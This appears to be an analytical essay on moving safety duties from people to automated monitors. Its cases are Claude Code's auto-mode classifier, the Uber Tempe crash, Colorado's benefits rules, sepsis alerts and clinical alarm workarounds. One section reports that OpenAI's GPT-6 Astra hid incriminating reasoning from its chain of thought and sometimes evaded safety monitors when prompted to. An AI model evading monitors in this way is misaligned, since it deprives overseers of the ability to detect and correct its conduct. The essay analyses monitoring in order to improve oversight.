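A user's approval had two functions. It could stop a dangerous command, and it also gave consent. The experiment measured only whether people stopped the dangerous command, so it doesn't show that the whole duty should pass to the classifier. A user may refuse a harmless command for a good reason, such as wanting to do the job another way or knowing that a colleague is using that server. The original requirement was roughly that Claude should run no command without the user's agreement. Under auto mode, Claude must not do certain kinds of harm unless the user seems to have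 agreed to them. The user now controls edits inside the project folder by inspecting them afterwards and undoing any they don't want.

The classifier's failures tend to come from misjudging what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but had taken something in the session as permission. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't mention. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A user who read an approval prompt would have known what they had meant by the request.

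That proviso matters because 86% of testers in the experiment agreed to a plainly dangerous command, and agreement given that freely doesn't count for much as consent. Anthropic called the classifier's 17% miss rate "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It designed the feature for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, and for work where careful approval isn't worth the trouble.

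The case is strong for those people. Many users had granted standing permissions so broad that almost any command could run without a prompt, and auto mode sets these aside so that the classifier can check the commands. Gusto, a customer Anthropic describes, adopted it because engineers were tired of prompts and were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Within Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. In another session, it flagged deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

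However, a default also applies to careful reviewers who have never changed the setting. They get a notice and can switch back with a keystroke, but until they do, they are in a mode that Anthropic considered arguably worse for them. The evidence supports offering auto mode to everyone and using it where there would otherwise be no checks. Making it the default assumes that careful reviewers are few, as the experiment suggests, or that they will notice the change.

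The user keeps some responsibility after handing over the task. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and asks them to use judgement about which work they let Claude do unattended. The user therefore has to recognise a high-stakes job without a prompt to remind them. If repeated blocks bring the user back, the user has to take over a problem they haven't been following, much like Bainbridge's operator in an emergency. Anthropic doesn't specify in its posts on auto mode who is responsible for a harmful command that the classifier allows, though customers' contracts may.

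### The crash in Tempe

Courts and investigators have already faced a version of this problem in road traffic. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail who was supposed to do what.

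Uber gave the software all the ordinary driving on a route the company had mapped, including turning, changing lanes and stopping at lights. The operator had to watch both the road and the system, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person because, it said, the new tablet had made note-taking simpler. The change also let Uber run more cars.

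The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

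The software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, without warning the operator. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within a fixed limit on braking force. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

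The Volvo that Uber had adapted came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, so their signals might interfere, and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found in track tests that a standard car either missed a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

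The technical obstacles were real, but engineers could overcome them. By the time Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radars' frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars now drove no faster than 25 mph.

On the night of the crash, Uber's plan for an emergency depended on the operator. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

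The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to a system that rarely fails. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her distraction doesn't fit the limit Bainbridge described, where a motivated person's attention gives out after half an hour of tedium, because she began streaming television at 9.16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. It seems more likely that she had learned from uneventful trips that she could watch television at work, and she is easier to blame for that.

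Uber could have learned the same thing from the cameras that pointed at the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

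### Who was left to answer for it

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to another county's attorney (Polk, 2019). Polk's office found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) observed, gave no further explanation. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) records the argument in court. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The defence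 also said she had been looking at a work messaging program and the phone with the television show was on the passenger seat.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names what may have happened here. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had limited control over it. According to the ethnography organisation EPIC's summary, this protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, and it may happen by accident or by design. An *Observer* column reproduced on the blog Memex groups the Uber driver with the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979.

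Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could not alter the software or turn Volvo's automatic braking back on, and she got no useful warning. But she could have watched the road, and NTSB concluded that doing so would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It is fair to blame her for that. The stronger complaint is that she alone faced criminal punishment, when other people had removed the second operator, disabled the automatic braking and left the recordings unwatched. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. But NTSB does not assign legal blame, so its findings cannot show that anyone at Uber committed a crime. Without the prosecutors' reasons, it is hard to say whether they misjudged the company's part or found no offence that matched it.

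An obvious reply to Elish is that organisations can assign responsibility in advance. If everyone knows before the machine starts who will answer for which failure, it is harder to blame the nearest person afterwards. A company can also train and pay people to take on that responsibility, and they can refuse the job if the terms are bad. This reply is sensible and works for a lot of dangerous work, such as surgery, where answering for an operation doesn't in itself make the surgeon a scapegoat.

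Uber had assigned responsibility in advance, at least to its operators. They had three weeks of training, a written list of duties and a rule against using phones. Uber had done much less to define everyone else's responsibilities. The NTSB found no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled that role as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The operator therefore had the clearest instructions but the least influence over the design, and it was easy to identify which instructions she had broken.

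Responsibility assigned in advance therefore has to cover the people who design and manage the system as well as the person who watches it, and each of them must have a task they can do. An attentive person could have braked in Tempe that night, but according to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that hires 254 operators for such work can expect some of them to stop watching, even if it can't tell which. It can fairly hold each operator to the rule about phones, but because it knew that somebody would break the rule, it should still answer for what happens when one of them does.

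After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing on its roads. That would make developers answer for the problem before it could cause a crash.

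Claude Code already assigns responsibility clearly in one small area. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the classifier lets such a command through, something Anthropic built to stop it has failed. If the user runs the command by hand, there is little doubt that the user made the decision.

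## What changes when a duty becomes a rule or a threshold

Before a machine can take over part of a duty, somebody has to restate the duty as a condition the machine can test. A smoke alarm can't test whether a family is in danger, so it tests for smoke. A measurement that stands in for the harm is called a proxy. Somebody has to choose the proxy, the threshold and the coverage, and harm can get through because of any one of these choices.

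Different people usually make these choices, and they may not see all of them as safety decisions. A threshold at least appears somewhere as a number, but a proxy can look like a technical detail, and a gap in coverage can look like a budget decision.

### Wrong rules in Colorado's benefits system

Public benefits provide one of the best-documented cases of a duty changing as programmers encoded it. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined several American systems, including the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Caseworkers entered a person's details, the system recommended a decision, and a worker reviewed and finalised it. Federal and state law set out who qualified. State programmers turned that law into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them.

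Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer using income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, in breach of Colorado law. The system also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required, so saving money does not explain all the errors.

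Citron's count relies on the state's own release notes, which recorded corrections, so it covers only the wrong rules that somebody found and doesn't show what share of all the rules were wrong. The wrong rules led to hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases, though errors can have causes other than a wrong rule.

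The system also used a strange proxy for homelessness. Federal law counts people as homeless if they are staying temporarily in someone else's home for up to 90 days. To apply this definition, the system had caseworkers choose a living situation from a list and then answer whether the person was a "beggar", a question no law required. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. If the system doesn't class her as homeless, she can't find out whether the caseworker misunderstood the two weeks, a programmer excluded everyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging counted against her.

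In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed this. Staff could not overrule the form because it was the only way to apply. Such omissions are especially hard to find afterwards because people who cannot apply never receive a refusal that anyone could count or appeal.

### Who decided, and why few people noticed

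Programmers made the rule that Colorado's cancer patients should lose Medicaid, probably without meaning to, and no official with authority over health policy seems to have decided on it. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Citron points out that programmers rarely know much about benefits policy and may prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, though she does not report finding this in Colorado.

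An automated rule can distort policy even when programmers are not to blame. Citron notes that front-line officials make up their own working rules when official policy is ambiguous, and that a system may automate those rules. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) reports that Ben Green and colleagues trace errors and policy distortions in legal software to the divide between computer science and law. If that is right, more careful programming would only partly solve the problem, because computer scientists and lawyers may each fail to see what the other has misunderstood.

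Citron argues that a programming mistake is in effect a policy, whatever anyone intended, because the agency applies it to everybody. She cites a federal appeals court which held that an agency had adopted a new rule when it followed a mere policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases; a computer follows its rules in every case. Her argument is persuasive about the effect on applicants, but intention still matters for the remedy. Officials can correct a mistake by going back to the law, while a deliberate policy has supporters who will defend it.

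Kenneth Bamberger, another American legal scholar, made a related argument about companies in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). Regulators often tell a company to manage a risk and leave it to work out how. The company turns to software, and the engineers who write it have to decide what the legal duty means before they can encode it. If managers and regulators then rely on the software's results, the engineers' interpretation effectively becomes the law. Caroline Bradley, reviewing the article for Jotwell after the financial crisis, recommended it to counter the assumption that a few new institutions and rule changes could make a significant difference to financial regulation.

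The qualifier "in effect" matters in Bamberger's argument because the engineers' reading governs only until somebody with the power to correct it compares it with the law. Colorado's encoded rules, for example, never replaced the law, and residents sued the state over their benefits. How much the engineers' reading matters therefore depends on how often such checks happen.

Colorado was slow to find the errors in its eligibility system. The state had not published the code. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and some notices told people only that they were not eligible. EDS had not tested whether the encoded rules matched the policy, and the state tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide. Caseworkers could in principle have caught the errors, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to accept a computer's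 answer and stop looking for evidence against it. She adds that workers who see themselves as data processors lose the motivation to learn the rules.

People did notice some of the errors. In May 2005, the *Denver Post* reported on a cancer survivor affected by the Medicaid rule, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. Publicity evidently wasn't enough when no one was required to act on it.

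Comparing an automated system with the law may become harder. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe understaffed state agencies that are trying out AI for benefits, including one that claimed its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Colorado's officials had decision tables they could read and correct, but a system that learns from past cases may have no such table and may also learn the caseworkers' mistakes.

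### How staffing can set a threshold

Thresholds can also produce mostly false alerts when harmful sessions are rare, even if the monitor's error rate is low. Suppose that an AI company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its policy is that staff review suspicious sessions. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real.

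The company's staff can read 200 alerts a day. If they choose alerts at random, they will find a harmful session about once every five or six days. So the managers raise the threshold. The monitor now flags only 0.01% of harmless sessions, but it flags only 50% of harmful ones.

| Average per day | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
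| Alerts staff read | 200 | about 105 (all) |
| Harmful sessions staff find | about 0.2 | 5 |

With the staff they have, the managers are right to raise the threshold, because it lets reviewers find more than 25 times as many harmful sessions. But the monitor now misses five harmful sessions a day, and nobody decided that missing half of them was acceptable. Staffing set this safety requirement, because the threshold was chosen to fit the number of alerts reviewers could read. With about fifty times as many reviewers, the company could have kept the original threshold and found nine of the ten.

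An outsider might not be able to tell from the company's promises that the monitor has become less sensitive. A statement that staff review every alert would become true only after the threshold was raised.

Reading the highest-scoring alerts first doesn't avoid the choice, because reviewers still get only as far down the list as their capacity allows. A second model could screen the alerts before people see them. It would have to dismiss about 98% of the false ones to bring the number down to 200, and every real one it dismissed would be another miss. The company could also let the monitor block sessions without human review, but at the original threshold that would stop about 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

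Gaps in coverage further reduce the number of harmful sessions caught. If a fifth of sessions run on a system that the monitor does not cover, and harm is equally common there, the raised threshold catches four harmful sessions a day instead of five. The example also assumes that someone knows there are ten harmful sessions a day. A real company would know only how its monitor performed on sessions that people had already labelled as harmful, so if the labels left out some kind of harm, the 90% figure would not reflect how well the monitor catches it.

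### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have dealt with all of this in trying to detect sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

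In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It still flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those had sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but flagged even more people, so the hospital could not fix both problems by changing the threshold.

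The model's proxies may have been part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. Wong and colleagues also note that the developer's comparison used outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

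Researchers often summarise a model's performance by the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's results on this measure ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It scored higher than the original at every site, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But the score summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a hospital has to use one. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends also reporting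 how many cases a model catches, and how many of its alerts are right, at the thresholds hospitals would use.

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan's alarm would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold, even though both sites had nominally installed the same product. The published rates imply that, at a threshold of 14, the model flagged roughly 50 patients a day at Michigan, about seven of whom went on to meet the criteria for sepsis.

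The alert burden also depends on what counts as a correct alert. If an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff at the four sites would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case. If sepsis can follow at any time during the stay, they would have to handle or silence 4 to 8. Hospitals can make the alarm less tiresome by suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, but this doesn't make it more accurate.

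The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, and that speed affects how many patients the alarm protects, as the number of reviewers did in the invented example.

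The definition of sepsis is a proxy. The study used the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria, and the second version of the model was trained on the same definition. As the study applied these criteria, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis the doctors never recognised or treated therefore counts as not having it. Such patients arguably need the alarm most, but the study would count an alarm for one of them as a false alert.

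An alert may also lead a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that sepsis rates did not change significantly when the hospitals switched models. This makes a large new effect less likely, although the hospitals were already using alerts from the original model. The study was not designed to test whether the new model saved lives.

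In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used the second. A hospital that changes versions needs a new threshold, because a score of 14 doesn't mean the same thing in both. In the car industry, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 specialists for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* and found that written accuracy thresholds and margins of uncertainty often lag behind the software. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a threshold may go out of date without anybody changing it.

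### OpenAI's goal without a number

Some requirements have no stated value. A current example is OpenAI's work on monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that monitorability has decreased compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought "a core goal", which implies that some degree of loss would be unacceptable, but the overview does not specify how much.

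OpenAI released Astra anyway, so it must have judged this loss tolerable or decided that other safeguards made up for it. It had reasons to, since the worrying results came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in the company's other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct.

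However, a flag is only a proxy for misconduct. The number of flags falls if a model behaves better, but also if the monitor detects less of its misconduct. The other tests make better behaviour a plausible explanation, but monitorability fell at the same time, so the drop in flags alone can't establish it.

OpenAI could set a numerical limit, for instance by requiring its monitors to catch nine out of ten sabotage attempts in a fixed set of tests. Staff would then know before a release what result should stop it, and outsiders could tell whether the company had kept to its limit. If each model is compared only with the previous one, a series of small losses could each seem acceptable.

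Researchers are still working out how to measure monitorability. A fixed set of tests might miss new kinds of evasion, and a developer might train its models in ways that improve the test result without making them easier to monitor. The experience with sepsis shows that this concern is serious, since a precise figure can depend heavily on a questionable definition. But it is mainly a reason not to treat one number as the whole requirement. OpenAI could still publish a provisional limit, explain how it measures monitorability, and change the test when a better one comes along.

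### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers have long argued about a more general version of this choice. In Citron's terms, a speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Under a rule, people know in advance what will happen, similar cases are treated alike, and officials find it harder to favour people they like. A rule also saves decision-makers from thinking through the same question again. A standard lets them consider the facts of the case and adapt to new circumstances. It can also force them to explain how they weighed competing considerations, which a rule may hide.

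Citron argues that automated systems inherently apply rules, because software fixes in advance what follows from a given set of facts. A decision to automate is therefore a decision to govern by rules. She thinks this is a good choice where consistency matters more than discretion, and a bad one where people need to plead circumstances that no programmer could anticipate. She worries that agencies will choose rules simply because they are cheaper to automate. According to one account she cites, computer specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to code.

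COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, defends open standards for a somewhat different reason. It argues that law must let people interpret and contest what a rule should mean in particular circumstances, and that some efforts to write law as code overlook this. Citron accepts that discretion also leaves room for prejudice, and suggests that software could list the factors an official should consider and require the official to record reasons.

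Her claim that software can only apply rules is less true now than it was in 2008. The classifier in Claude Code judges whether something the user wrote amounts to permission, which is closer to applying a standard. This makes the classifier more flexible than a decision table, but it's harder to compare what it does with what its designers meant, because their written instructions don't settle every case.

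The case for standards is strongest for the duty itself and for the people who judge whether a monitor serves it. An instruction to protect patients from sepsis should not become an instruction to catch 60% of the cases that meet Sepsis-3. The case is much weaker for the alarm threshold. A monitor that scores patients or sessions must act at some score, so leaving that score out of a policy only makes it harder to find out who chose it and why.

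Writing down a precise rule is not enough either. Colorado's programmers encoded the law on Medicaid for cancer patients incorrectly, even though the law was clear. But because the law was written down, people could show that the code was wrong. The company in the invented example could give its customers a similar advantage by publishing the share of harmful sessions it expects to miss. Few companies would want to publish a figure of 50%, and customers might well ask what it would cost to hire more reviewers.

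## How operators override, avoid and repair monitors

People who work with a monitor can override its warnings, silence it, work around it or make up for its faults. An override dismisses or countermands a particular warning or block, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs despite a warning about them, but the monitor can still give later warnings. Silencing also stops warnings that nobody has seen yet, as when a nurse turns off a bedside alarm for the night. In a workaround, people get the job done by avoiding the monitor, which may keep running normally without registering what they are really doing. Repair is the extra work people do to make a poor monitor serve its purpose, such as checking a patient's records to find out whether an alert is genuine.

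Overrides are easier to study than workarounds or repairs because they usually leave a log entry. Workarounds can leave a log that looks like perfect compliance, and repairs can make a bad monitor look good.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might react with another, set off an allergy or need a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are weak. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For drug-interaction alerts, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*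 (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found an average of 79.8%. In the 2024 analysis, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so its average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

Doctors may have good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are careless. The alert may tell them something they already know, and one of the most common reasons they give is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Other alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record, and the doctor's only sensible response was to dismiss it.

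To find out which overrides are justified, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to compare them with clinical guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether overrides are justified, as the results below from one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

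| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors dismissed allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but in the judges' view they were more than eight times as likely to respond wrongly to an interaction alert.

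Judges within a study tend to agree closely on whether an override was appropriate, but results can differ widely between studies. In two studies of intensive care in 2016 and 2017, 82% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate in one and none in the other. A gap that wide probably reflects differences in the criteria more than differences between the doctors. Evidence about harm is also limited, since only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review examined patient outcomes.

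Inappropriate overrides can still put patients at risk of serious harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most, and classed 68.2% as appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 put patients at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels, and 26 put them at greater risk of heart damage.

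### Is it fatigue?

People usually blame these mistakes on alert fatigue, also called alarm fatigue, in which staff get so many irrelevant warnings that they start to ignore all of them. This is plausible, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the real ones. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures the supposed cause and not the fatigue.

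Ray and colleagues argue that doctors with alert fatigue would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ widely, as they did in Nanji's study, doctors may be misjudging particular alerts, or the software may be presenting them badly. Fewer alerts would help a doctor who has stopped reading them, but a doctor who underestimates the danger of a drug interaction needs a clearer explanation of it, and removing alerts could take away an important warning. Ray and colleagues would measure fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, much like the decline Anthropic reported among its testers as they approved more commands.

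Hospitals can also make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of error, so strictness may not explain all of the difference. Still, 51,629 of 52,146 reminders had no effect, which makes their value doubtful. Stricter alerts can push doctors towards workarounds.

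### Silencing an alarm

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned them in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) about alarms on bedside monitors, ventilators and other devices. It reported 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm signal. In 25, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. Reporting was mostly voluntary, so these figures can't show how often such events happen or whether they were becoming more common.

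Staff might want to turn alarms off because, according to the alert, a single patient's devices can give several hundred signals a day, and between 85% and 99% need no clinical response. Sometimes these unneeded signals occur because the alarm limits are too tight for the patient or an electrode has dried out. The commission called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, though Ray and colleagues' findings suggest that nobody had a good way to tell when it was present.

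However, the commission also recommended guidelines for adjusting alarm limits to the individual patient and identifying clinically unnecessary signals. A nurse who widens the limits on a heart monitor may therefore be following this advice, if the patient is an athlete with a naturally slow pulse, or may be creating the hazard the commission described. The setting could be the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the patient can tell them apart.

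On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico ignited on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven workers. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the official investigation that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors still detected gas and displayed it on a panel on the bridge, but an officer there had to sound the alarm manually to alert the rest of the rig. According to Williams, managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning, and he had complained about the setting.

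Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that it had chosen the setting deliberately, in line with accepted maritime practice, because otherwise any one of hundreds of local alarms might set off the general alarm. This was a serious reason, because if the siren had repeatedly woken the about 126 people on board for nothing, some might have been slower to get up for a real fire.

The alarm system was meant to warn everyone on board in time to get to safety. It had come to alert only the bridge, whose officers would decide whether to sound the general alarm. Management and the technicians knew this, but crew asleep in their cabins may not have known that the general alarm depended on an officer's decision. Andrea Fleytas, one of the officers on the bridge that night, testified that a large number of gas alarms lit up at once. The general alarm did not sound until after an explosion. The US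 Coast Guard's 2011 report listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's failings, along with poor training in when to shut down the engines. It is uncertain whether an earlier general alarm would have saved any of the eleven who died, since many were working close to the well.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

A hospital barcode system is meant to ensure that each patient gets the right drug and dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the system warns the nurse if they do not match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines what nurses did when scanning was difficult. The researchers shadowed and observed nurses, interviewed staff at five hospitals, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from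 four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, carts, clipboards or the scanner itself, and some wore several as bracelets. Scanning a copy confirms only that the medicine matches the sticker, even if a different patient is in the bed. Others scanned one package several times when a dose needed several, assuming that all the tablets were the same. Some took the scanner into the room but left its computer cart in the corridor, so they could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient.

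Most of the causes were mundane. Carts did not fit through the door or had to stay plugged into a socket in the hall. Patients chewed their wristbands. Batteries died, so staff kept them charging constantly, which made them fail sooner. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. The researchers counted an override whenever a nurse recorded a dose without a confirming scan, whether or not there had been a warning. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan, but not why. The override rate therefore mainly measured how often scanning failed, and only to a small extent how often nurses disagreed with a warning.

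The records also miss the more worrying practice of scanning a barcode on a doorjamb, which looks the same in the log as scanning one on a wrist. A hospital that penalised nurses for overrides but did nothing about the batteries and wristbands might get a lower override rate and more barcodes on doorjambs. Koppel and colleagues inferred the possible errors from the steps nurses had skipped, but didn't measure how often each workaround happened or how many patients it harmed.

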